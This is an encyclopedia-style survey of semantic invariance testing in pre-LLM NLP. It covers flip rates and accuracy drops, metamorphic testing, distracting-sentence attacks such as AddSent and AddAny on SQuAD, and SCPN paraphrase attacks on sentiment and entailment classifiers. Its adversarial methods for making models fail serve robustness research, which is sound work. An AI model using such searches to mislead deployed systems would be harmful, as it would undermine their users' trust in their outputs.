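# Semantic invariance testing in NLP before large language models

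## What an invariance test measures

Semantic invariance testing is a method for checking natural language processing (NLP) systems, which do tasks such as classifying text, translating it and answering questions about it. A tester rewrites an input without changing its meaning, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the output stays the same. Researchers developed most of the techniques between 2018 and 2021, before large language models came into general use.

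Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe a typical failure in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. They gave a question-answering model a paragraph about several high-profile cases involving teachers in the United States. When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When they changed "What has" to "What's", the model answered "teacher misconduct". The two questions mean the same thing, but the second answer is wrong because the publicity did not result in misconduct.

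### The definition

Let f be a model, x an input and x' a rewrite of x with the same meaning. The model passes the test on this pair if f(x) = f(x'). A change of output after a rewrite is called a flip. Ribeiro and colleagues write SemEq(x, x') for a function that equals 1 when two texts mean the same and 0 otherwise, so a failure is any pair with SemEq(x, x') = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x').

This definition does not include the correct answer, so a tester can run the test on unlabelled text, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes. SemEq is the harder problem because no program computes it reliably. Testers instead use synonym lists, paraphrase generators or human judgement. A flip counts against the model only if the rewrite was valid, so careful studies have people check a sample of the rewrites.

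Some tests apply one fixed rewrite to every input. Others search for a rewrite that makes the model fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone constructs or selects to make a model fail.

### Tasks and models

Most of the tests from this period used one of five tasks. Three of them appear in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a widely used collection of nine English-language tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a text as positive or negative; the GLUE version has 67,000 training sentences from film reviews. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, the model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing; the best-known dataset has 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora.

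Reading comprehension was usually tested on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Each answer is a segment of the passage. Because an answer can be partly right, the usual score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. "Teacher misconduct" contains two of the five words of the correct answer and no wrong ones, which gives an F1 of about 57%. The failure described above is therefore plainly a flip, but the model still gets more than half the credit for the question. The fifth task, visual question answering, pairs a question with a picture. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked one such model for the "color" of a tray, it answered pink, and when they asked for the "colour", it answered green.

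The models changed faster than the tasks did. The simplest represent a text by counts of its words or short word sequences. Recurrent networks process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary, so word order can matter. Google released BERT in 2018 after pretraining it on more than three billion words of unlabelled text. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The gaps between these kinds of model are modest in ordinary tests. On the Quora questions, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) measured accuracies of 83.2% for a word-count model, 86.3% for a recurrent network and 90.5% for BERT in *PAWS*. Prompted language models, the last kind to appear, need no training on the task because the user states it in the input. Testers can therefore also vary the wording of that instruction.

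### When two inputs count as the same

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance test as one in which the tester changes the input without changing the correct label and expects the model's prediction to stay the same. Whether a change preserves meaning in this sense depends on the model's task. In sentiment analysis, a tester can replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message begging an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, because the message is no more positive or negative than before, even though it expresses a different wish. When the model judges whether two Quora questions are duplicates, a politician's name must be replaced in both questions, since otherwise they would be about different people.

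In reading comprehension, whether a change preserves the answer also depends on where it is made. *What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced a person's name everywhere it occurred in a SQuAD passage and its question, and BERT's F1 fell only from 82.0 to 81.9. Changing a name in the question alone can make it unanswerable. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a passage in which Spanish forces capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. If "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in a question about what the fort was renamed to after the attack, the passage no longer contains an answer.

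A rewrite can also change an input's meaning without changing the correct output. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) give the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis that some outdoor activities are in order. Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the premise's meaning, but the premise still entails the hypothesis. To handle such cases, they assume an oracle O that returns the true label of any input, and require the original input x and its rewrite x' to have the same label, O(x') = O(x), rather than the same meaning.

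For most tasks, keeping the correct output the same is a looser condition than keeping the meaning the same. But one GLUE task asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and there a rewrite can keep the meaning and still reverse the correct label. A workable definition of a meaning-preserving rewrite is therefore a changed version of an input that should receive the same correct output for the task at hand.

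### Two opposite faults

A model is oversensitive if it changes its output when only the wording has changed, and overstable if it keeps its output when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew this distinction by comparing reading comprehension models with image classifiers. Noise too faint for people to see can change an image classifier's label, whereas the reading comprehension models treated a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881 as much the same. Chen and colleagues call the two faults fickleness and obstinacy, and Welbl and colleagues use the term undersensitivity for overstability.

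In the oracle notation, and for an input that the model originally gets right:

- oversensitivity: O(x') = O(x), but f(x') ≠ f(x)
- overstability: O(x') ≠ O(x), but f(x') = f(x)

An invariance test can detect only oversensitivity, where a model changes its output even though the meaning of the input has not changed. A program that labels every film review "positive" is useless, but it passes every invariance test. A program that gave a new answer to every new string of characters would fail every test, though it would never be overstable, meaning that it would never keep the same output when a change in meaning called for a different one. A pure word-count model is a more realistic example. It cannot tell "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York", so its output stays the same whether or not reordering the words changes the meaning.

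A model can be both over-sensitive to changes that preserve meaning and over-stable under changes that alter it. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both faults in a recurrent model that replies to requests for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. They scored each reply by whether it named the same technical actions as a reference reply. The model scored 5.94 on the original conversations and 4.25 when a program paraphrased them. When Niu and Bansal instead negated the first verb of each utterance, which should call for a different reply, the score against the old reference was 6.06, not statistically different from the original score.

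BERT shows overstability too. It still answered "San Mateo" to the question about Robert Oppenheimer, with a probability of 99%, compared with 98% for the original, sensible question. The model that scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs scored only 33.5% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs with the same words in a different order.

Reducing one fault can make the other worse. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on textual entailment with random synonym substitutions, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of attacks that swapped in an antonym rose from 56% to 63%. Some of those antonym successes are not real errors, because not every antonym changes the correct label, as the weather example shows. This inflates both antonym figures but is unlikely to explain the rise, because the attack method was the same before and after.

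### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The most commonly reported measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the rewrites. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose output changes, but papers differ on which changes they count. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin count only changes from a correct output to a wrong one. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a changed prediction as a failure only if the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1.

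The two measures can come apart badly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 78 in a new wording. The drop is 2 points. Let L be the number of questions the model loses (right before, wrong after) and G the number it gains (wrong before, right after). Then 80 − L + G = 78, so L = G + 2, and the number of questions whose correctness changed is

L + G = 2G + 2.

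G can range from 0 to 20, because only 20 questions were wrong to begin with. The total is therefore between 2 and 42.

| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 78 | 58 |
| Right only in the original wording (L) | 2 | 22 |
| Right only in the new wording (G) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 20 | 0 |
| **Correctness changed** | **2** | **42** |

In the right-hand column, the model gives a different answer to nearly half the questions, but accuracy drops by 2 points, just as it does in the left-hand column. A study that counts only correct-to-wrong flips, as a share of the 80 initially correct answers, would report anything from 2.5% to 27.5% for the same drop in accuracy.

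A wrong answer can also change into a different wrong answer. This does not raise the ceiling if each question has a single correct answer, because at least one of any two differing outputs must then be wrong. The number of differences therefore cannot exceed the total errors across both wordings, here 20 + 22. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this bound for two models on the same inputs in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, and the same argument applies to one model and two wordings. For two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that the models can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

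Real systems can change many of their predictions while their accuracy stays almost the same. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier several times, changing only the random elements of training. Accuracy stayed close to 91.7%, yet any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the images, roughly half the maximum possible at that accuracy. For text, *What's in a Name?* took 218 sentence pairs from a paraphrase identification dataset and tried up to 50 replacement company names in each. For about 13% of the pairs, at least one replacement changed BERT's prediction. The F1 was 84.8 with the original names, 79.9 with the worst replacement for each pair and 90.0 with the best. New names helped about as much as they hurt, and when gains and losses balance like this, an average over random replacements shows almost no drop.

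### Success within a number of attempts

Adversarial tests report something else again: the share of inputs for which a search finds at least one rewrite that makes the model fail. The search normally starts from inputs the model gets right, so gains cannot cancel losses. (The consensus score, a later measure, approaches the matter from the other side and gives credit only when the model answers every question in a set of rephrasings correctly.)

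The success rate depends on the length of the search as well as on the model. If each rewrite had an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, ten attempts would succeed on 18% of inputs and fifty on 64%. Rewrites of one sentence are not independent, so real success rates will grow differently, but they still rise with more attempts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin allowed the people in their experiment ten attempts per example. Welbl and colleagues, who were searching for overstability, replaced words in SQuAD questions with others of the same part of speech. One round of replacements with 32 candidates succeeded on more than 60% of the questions, and a larger search raised this to 95%. Some of these successes were spurious. When they read a sample of successful attacks from a large search, only 51% of those made by this kind of replacement were well-formed questions that had a different answer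 or no answer in the passage.

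## Origins up to 2017: paraphrase collections, software testing and distracting sentences

Researchers knew long before 2018 that a change of wording could change a system's answer. In *Answering the Question You Wish They Had Asked*, Duboue and Chu-Carroll (2006) asked their question-answering system at IBM "Who invented the telephone?", and it answered Alexander Graham Bell. When they asked who is credited with the invention of the telephone, the top answer was Gutenberg, and Bell came fourth. They tried both wordings on several public web systems, and all of those also behaved differently on the two. But they wanted to find the wording that a system handled best. Most work on the problem over the next decade had the same practical aim, and it also needed a supply of paraphrases.

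### Paraphrases by way of another language

Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005), in *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, found a way to extract paraphrases from translated text, which is far more plentiful than pairs of English texts with the same content. Their method, bilingual pivoting, treats two English phrases as possible paraphrases if both correspond to the same foreign phrase. In their German-English collection, "unter Kontrolle" matches "under control" in one sentence and "in check" in another, so those two become a candidate pair. The score for replacing phrase e₁ with phrase e₂ adds up the contributions of every foreign phrase f that links them:

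p(e₂ | e₁) = Σ_f p(f | e₁) · p(e₂ | f)

The first factor is the probability that e₁ translates as f, and the second is the probability that f translates back as e₂. Both come from counting how often the phrases line up in the translated text.

Sharing a translation is only fair evidence that two phrases share a meaning. Bannard and Callison-Burch took 46 phrases, substituted the top-scoring paraphrase of each into real sentences, and asked two native speakers whether the result was grammatical and kept the meaning. When people had corrected the alignment between the two languages by hand, 74.9% of the substitutions passed both tests, though the candidate paraphrases for "crystal clear" still included "very unclear". With automatic alignment, which any large collection has to rely on, 48.9% passed both, and about 35% did not keep the meaning.

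Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) built PPDB, a paraphrase database, by applying pivoting to 106 million sentence pairs covering 22 foreign languages. The English part has 221 million entries, although 52 million of them pair an expression with itself. For "thrown into jail" it lists "arrested", "imprisoned" and "locked up", along with some errors. An older method, which groups phrases that occur in similar contexts, finds "arrested" for "thrown into prison", but also "began the trial of" and "ordered the execution of". Each PPDB entry has scores that users can use to filter out doubtful paraphrases. When the three researchers rated 1,900 paraphrases from 1 to 5, average quality rose as they discarded more low-scoring entries. Anyone who builds test rewrites from such a database therefore has to trade quantity for reliability.

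### Systems that reworded the question

Duboue and Chu-Carroll paraphrased questions by back-translation, running each one through a translation program into another language and back into English. From 712 questions and up to 11 intermediate languages, they obtained 15,802 paraphrases. Roughly 30% of these made the system's answer worse, 65% made no difference and 5% made it better. In 2018, other researchers used back-translation on a much larger scale to train paraphrase generators.

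They scored answers by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A better wording gained 0.5 on average and a worse one lost 0.75, so a paraphrase picked at random should change the score by about

0.05 × 0.5 − 0.30 × 0.75 = −0.20.

Picking a wording at random lowered the average from 0.345 to 0.156. Always picking the best wording would have raised it to 0.48, but the trained selector reached only 0.347. It replaced 14 of the 712 questions and improved two.

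The 30% can't be read as a failure rate from an invariance test, because many of the paraphrases were ungrammatical and Duboue and Chu-Carroll did not report how many kept their meaning. In one of their examples, the toxins "most hazardous to expectant mothers" became those "more dangerous to the pregnant women".

*Paraphrase-Driven Learning for Open Question Answering* (Fader, Zettlemoyer and Etzioni, 2013) describes a system that translates questions into database queries. The system learned which wordings lead to the same query from 18 million pairs of questions that WikiAnswers users had marked as equivalent. For example, if "What is the population of New York?" and "How big is NYC?" form a pair, the system can learn that "big" may refer to population. The pairs were noisy, and only 55 of 100 that the researchers checked were real paraphrases. Learning from them still raised the share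 of test questions answered correctly from 10% to 42%, though the share of given answers that were correct fell from 84% to 77%.

Fader and colleagues' test set was very close to an invariance test. It had 698 questions in 37 groups, and all the questions in a group were supposed to have the same answers. The researchers removed false paraphrases by hand. But they scored each question separately and did not report how often the answers within a group agreed.

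Dong, Mallinson and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Paraphrase for Question Answering*, let the system consider several wordings at once. It generates a set of paraphrases q′ of the question q, answers each of them, and weights the answers:

p(a | q) = Σ_q′ p(a | q′) · p(q′ | q)

The sum includes the original question. The second factor is a weight that the system learns from questions with known answers, so it favours wordings that lead to correct answers. On GraphQuestions, a set of questions about a large database, the method raised F1 from 15.9 to 20.4. A plain average over the paraphrases reached only 16.1, so nearly all of the gain came from the learned weights.

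A rewording can help a system without being a paraphrase. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a program to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for a question-answering model, without access to the model's inner workings. The program was rewarded for the quality of the model's answers. With 20 rewrites per clue and a second network to choose among the answers, F1 rose from 34.6 to 45.6. For a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, the program's first choice was "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Almost all of its first choices (99.8%) began with "What is name". An adversarial test runs the same kind of search for wordings that make a model fail, and it too can produce unnatural language unless the search is constrained.

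### Testing a program when the right output is unknown

The form of the invariance test comes from software engineering and is older than most of this work. An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the right output, but for many programs the right output is hard to determine. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed taking an input that the program has already processed, deriving a new input from it, and checking whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

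The sine function gives a simple example, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. Suppose a program computes the sine by the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small x. For x = 1 it returns 0.842. A tester without a table of sines can't tell whether that is right. But for π − 1, about 2.142, the program returns 0.880. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong, and the tester has found the fault without knowing the sine of either number.

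Passing is much weaker evidence, as in any invariance test: a program that returned exactly twice the sine would pass too.

The property that links the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of a function over a sequence of inputs and their outputs, and calls the original input the source and the derived one the follow-up. The relation need not be equality. In an example from 1998, a program finds the shortest path between two points in a network, which is hard to check by hand when the network is large. If the path from x to y passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the distance from x to y. Other relations require equality. Swapping x and y must give the same distance if every link runs both ways, and exchanging two equations in a system of linear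 equations must not change the solution.

Invariance tests, including those in *Beyond Accuracy*, are metamorphic tests whose relation is f(x′) = f(x). We can't prove that two questions mean the same thing the way we can prove with algebra that exchanging two equations leaves their solution unchanged.

### Why images were an imperfect model

Adversarial examples for image classifiers were the third source. Jia and Liang cite Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) on invisible noise that changes a classifier's label. An image contains many thousands of numbers, and each can change by an amount too small to see. If a classifier adds up pixel values xᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢ, changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which can be large with enough pixels, even when ε is tiny.

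The method also makes validity easy to establish, since noise that nobody can see doesn't change what an image shows. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and replacing even one, such as "domestic" with "foreign", can reverse a sentence's meaning. The nearest counterpart to invisible noise is a paraphrase. Jia and Liang considered automatic paraphrasing but rejected it because, they argued, most edits to a sentence change its meaning and high-precision paraphrases are hard to generate. The 48.9% pass rate for automatic pivoting supports their decision, although that figure was twelve years old by then.

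### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang instead left the question and the original passage alone and added a sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence had to resemble the question without answering it. Their main procedure, AddSent, builds it in four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
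2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list of 26 types, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others discard versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the true answer.

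AddSent then tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The procedure changes a sentence's meaning on purpose, which is much easier than preserving the meaning in a paraphrase.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Under attack, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best model scored 46.6. Part of the fall came from searching for the version each model handled worst. When they instead added one approved, irrelevant sentence at random, without consulting the model, the scores they list for the sixteen models also average about 46.6, which is still a fall of nearly 29 points.

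A more aggressive procedure, AddAny, searches for a sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, that misleads the model. It cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. However, the sequences were much less effective against models they had not been chosen to mislead. Those that cut one model's F1 to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61.

People did far better than the models, with an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 with one random sentence added. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the cases in which AddSent fooled a model, and found only one added sentence that could be taken as answering the question (the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic"). Few later tests of this kind have been shown to have such clean inputs.

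This is formally an invariance test, and a failure would count as oversensitivity under the formulas for whole inputs. Jia and Liang call it overstability because they look at individual sentences, and the model has treated an added sentence with a different meaning as if it answered the question. The errors fit this account, since the model took its wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of the failures. Models were also more robust when the question was short, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it.

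Training on such examples helped less than it first appeared to. One model, retrained with unedited AddSent sentences, scored 70.4 under AddSent, up from 34.8. When Jia and Liang changed the list of fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A later procedure, AddSent-Diverse, varied the distractors to prevent such shortcuts, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

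### Build It, Break It

People can also write test inputs by hand. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition in which some teams built systems and others tried to break them. Most of the activity was in sentiment analysis of film reviews. A breaking team took a sentence from a review, made a small change and supplied the correct label for both versions. The change could keep the label, as when "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", or reverse it. A pair counted as breaking a system if the system labelled exactly one of the two sentences correctly.

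Sentence pairs from four teams broke each of the six sentiment systems between 24% and 29% of the time. These percentages combine the two faults. When one team changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a favourable review, two systems based on short word sequences switched to "negative", which is oversensitivity. The other fault appeared when another team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turned a complaint into mild praise, and all six systems still predicted "negative". A system that gets both sentences wrong doesn't count as broken, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a good result.

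The two teams that relied on varied linguistic changes scored highest, at 31.2 and 28.7 on a scale that gives more credit for breaking accurate systems. A team that generated its pairs mostly with a program, under some human supervision, scored 19.3. But writing pairs by hand did not guarantee that they were valid. Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable, and some pairs differed so much that it was impossible to tell which change had caused the failure. They recommended that future competitions define a minimal pair more strictly and have outside annotators check the labels, at least for examples another team disputes.

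## Generating paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure, 2018

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) used automatic paraphrases as test inputs, although Jia and Liang had judged them too unreliable for this in 2017. Its syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) takes a sentence and a description of a grammatical structure, and generates a paraphrase with that structure. A tester can then choose how to vary the sentence structure, for example by moving a phrase to the front, instead of accepting whatever a translation program returns.

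### Fifty million pairs

SCPN needed far more training paraphrases than people could write. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, produced them by back-translation. They started from a collection of 51 million pairs of Czech and English sentences, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated the Czech into English and paired each result with the existing English sentence. For instance, "It was good in spite of the taste" is paired with "despite the flavor, it felt good". The translation took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. They chose this collection partly because its sentences varied in structure and were short, which makes machine translation easier.

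Some pairs are much looser, such as "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you". To measure the noise, Wieting and Gimpel gave every pair an automatic similarity score, and two experts read 100 pairs from each of five score bands. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, compared with 2 in the bottom band. Wieting and Gimpel estimated that about 30 million pairs were strong paraphrases, but weighting each band by its size gives about 26 million of 47 million, or 56%. Another 28% were roughly equivalent but lost or changed something important, and 16% were not equivalent.

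### From template to sentence

To label the pairs by structure, Iyyer and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out how the parts of a sentence fit together. For "She drove home." the parse, without the words, is

(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

This parse describes a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), in this case just a pronoun, and a verb phrase (VP), which contains a past-tense verb and another noun phrase. A template is the top two levels of a parse, here S → NP VP.

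They ran the parser over both sentences of every pair, so nobody had to label anything by hand. They then trained two recurrent networks of the same design:

- The parse generator receives the parse of the first sentence and the template of the second, and learns to produce the second sentence's full parse.
- The paraphrase network receives the first sentence and the full parse of the second, and learns to produce the second sentence.

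They also trained on each pair in reverse, to offset the habits of the translation program.

The paraphrase network writes one word at a time. At each step, its input combines the previous word, a weighted average over the source sentence and a weighted average over the target parse. The weights change with each word, so when the network writes the opening phrase, it can give the most weight to the part of the parse that describes that phrase. The network can also copy words directly from the source.

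The parse generator is needed because a full parse is too detailed for a user to specify. In early experiments, Iyyer and colleagues gave the paraphrase network only a template, and its output often lost the original meaning and consisted of short, formulaic sentences.

One of their examples comes from a film review: "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer."

1. The parser analyses the sentence.
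2. The user picks a template, here (S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP)), which asks for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
3. The parse generator fills in the lower levels. A parse that suits this sentence would put a preposition and a clause with an "-ing" verb inside the prepositional phrase.
4. The paraphrase network writes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."
5. Two filters compare the result with the original. They discard it if the overlap in short word sequences is below 0.5 or if a similarity score is below 0.7.

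This rewrite clearly keeps the meaning. A sentiment classifier that had labelled the original correctly got it wrong.

Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M rather than choosing templates to fit each sentence, so some templates do not suit a given sentence. "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" with one template, but "look at the time the thief comes" with another.

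The filters are meant to remove such failures, but the similarity score barely depends on word order because it compares averages of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words and three-letter sequences. A rewrite that swaps who did what to whom can therefore score close to the maximum. Only the overlap filter takes any account of word order.

### Did the outputs keep the meaning and follow the template?

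Iyyer and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate each of 100 filtered paraphrases from SCPN, and did the same for plain back-translation through Czech. They used only paraphrases whose template differed from the source's, so neither system could score well by copying. The workers judged that 18.3% of SCPN's template outputs were not paraphrases, compared with 17.7% for back-translation. The shares of fully grammatical paraphrases were also close, at 62.3% for SCPN and 65.0% for back-translation.

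*Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) repeated the evaluation with the same three-point scale and similar filtering, but its raters rejected more of SCPN's outputs, 39.3%. They also rejected 34.3% of the outputs of an ordinary paraphrase generator with no control over structure, so much of the difference between the two evaluations probably comes from the raters or the sentences. This makes absolute validity figures hard to compare across such studies.

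To test how well SCPN controlled sentence structure, Iyyer and colleagues parsed its outputs and counted how many exactly matched the top two levels of the target parse. When SCPN received the true parse of the target sentence, 64.5% matched. When it received a parse generated from the template, 51.6% did. The parse generator followed the template 99.9% of the time, so the drop occurred when the paraphrase network wrote the sentence. They suspect that errors in the lower levels of the generated parses made that network less accurate. Exact matching is a strict test, since many of the outputs that failed differed from the target by a single phrase.

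Plain back-translation matched the target structure only 11.1% of the time and kept the template of its input 28.7% of the time. SCPN without its parse input kept the original template more often, at 38.6%. The parse input therefore does give testers control over sentence structure, but they get the particular structure they ask for only about half the time.

### Breaking sentiment and entailment classifiers

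The main experiment used two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is the source of the film-review sentences in GLUE, many of them complicated. SICK is a textual entailment dataset with short, simple sentences, and Iyyer and colleagues rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. Both experiments used a recurrent network that reads text in both directions as the classifier.

For each example, SCPN produced paraphrases from ten templates drawn at random from the twenty, and back-translation supplied its ten most probable outputs. An example counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. To measure validity, Iyyer and colleagues had three workers label each of 100 adversarial examples from each system, then compared their answers with the original label.

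| Dataset | Source of rewrites | Broken | Original label confirmed | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

SCPN broke about twice as many SST examples as back-translation did, and more of its adversarial examples were valid. It did better partly because its paraphrases vary more. Back-translation mostly swaps words, as when "far more pleasurable" becomes "much more enjoyable", and ten similar outputs test a classifier in fewer different ways. Even so, those small changes broke a fifth of the examples in both datasets, which Iyyer and colleagues called alarming.

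### Why "broken" is not a failure rate

The 41.8% in the table is the share of sentences that broke the SST classifier, not the share of valid rewrites it got wrong. A sentence counts as broken if even one of its ten attempted paraphrases turns a right answer into a wrong one. If all ten paraphrases of every sentence pass the filters, the share of rewrites that cause such an error could be anywhere from 4.2%, if each broken sentence has only one, to 41.8%, if all ten do.

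Some of the apparent errors may also have been correct labels. Workers did not confirm the original label for about 23% of SCPN's adversarial examples. One SST sentence begins "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" and goes on to say that the film's characters are convincing even when the script is not. SCPN's version drops "moody, heartbreaking" but keeps the complaint about the script, so if a classifier changes its label, the new label may be reasonable. People also disagree about the sentiment of unaltered sentences, though, so some of the 23% may be ordinary disagreement.

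Multiplying 41.8% by 77.1%, which gives about 32%, does not properly correct the failure rate for invalid paraphrases. If three paraphrases of a sentence fool the classifier, the sentence still counts as broken when only one of them is valid. A true failure rate must also count the valid paraphrases that the classifier handled correctly, but the workers labelled only paraphrases that had fooled it. Validity among all the paraphrases was probably higher than 77%, because a paraphrase that has lost the original sentiment is more likely to appear as a failure.

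The share of broken examples also depends on the set-up. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the SST test in *Syntactically-Informed Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Non-Parallel Data*. They used SCPN and the same kind of classifier, but with the ten most frequent templates and a different filter. SCPN broke 29.2% of the examples, and people confirmed the label for 72.2% of the adversarial examples they checked.

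Checking rewrites one at a time is slow. Also in 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues derived general rules from back-translated paraphrases, so that people could approve each rule once instead.

### Retraining on the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues then added SCPN's paraphrases to the training data and retrained the classifiers. The share of broken examples fell from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK. Accuracy on the original test sets hardly changed, going from 83.1% to 83.0% on SST and from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK. Training on back-translated paraphrases reduced the share of examples broken by back-translation on SICK but made almost no difference on SST, where it also lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

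The training and test paraphrases came from the same templates, so, as Iyyer and colleagues point out, the experiment shows robustness only to the templates SCPN used. A classifier could have learned to handle sentences that open with a prepositional phrase, for example, without becoming more robust to other structural changes. Jia and Liang's retrained model had failed in this way when they moved the distracting sentence.

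### Better generators, and what testers did with them

SCPN's most obvious weakness was that it used the same templates for every sentence, and later researchers tried several ways to fix this. *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019) replaces the template with an example sentence whose structure the output should imitate. *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* (2020) also uses an example sentence and lets the user choose how closely to follow it. Both methods still need someone to find a suitable example.

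Goyal and Durrett used a program that generates possible rearrangements of each sentence. It first replaces two phrases with placeholders, so "If it continues to rain I will carry an umbrella" becomes "If S I will VP". A network then produces new orders, such as "I will VP if S". The program repeats this inside the smaller phrases and combines the results. An automatic similarity filter rejected 15.9% of the program's paraphrases, compared with 40.6% of SCPN's. The remaining paraphrases were slightly less varied than SCPN's.

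Sun, Ma and Peng (2021), in *AESOP*, combined a pretrained language model with structures retrieved from the paraphrases of similarly built sentences. Their human checks separate the two improvements:

| Share of paraphrases judged valid | Quora questions | ParaNMT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN with its ten templates | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| Pretrained model with the same ten templates | 58.0% | 49.0% |
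| Pretrained model with retrieved structures | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the gain on the Quora questions came from the better model, but on the ParaNMT sentences the choice of structure also mattered a great deal. Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) reported that the program still outscored ChatGPT prompted with five examples at paraphrasing to a given structure.

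Other researchers tried to do without paraphrase pairs, which few languages have in large numbers. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, trained a network to rebuild a sentence from its parse and an unordered list of its words. Given a different parse, it writes a paraphrase. The network has to infer which noun is the subject and which is the object from which words usually occur together, so it may swap them in a sentence like "man bites dog". Human raters accepted 76.3% of its filtered outputs as paraphrases, compared with 86.0% for back-translation. Yang and colleagues also trained a generator on unpaired text. In their test, it broke 28.0% of SST examples, nearly as many as SCPN, but 68.0% of its adversarial examples were valid, a smaller share than SCPN's.

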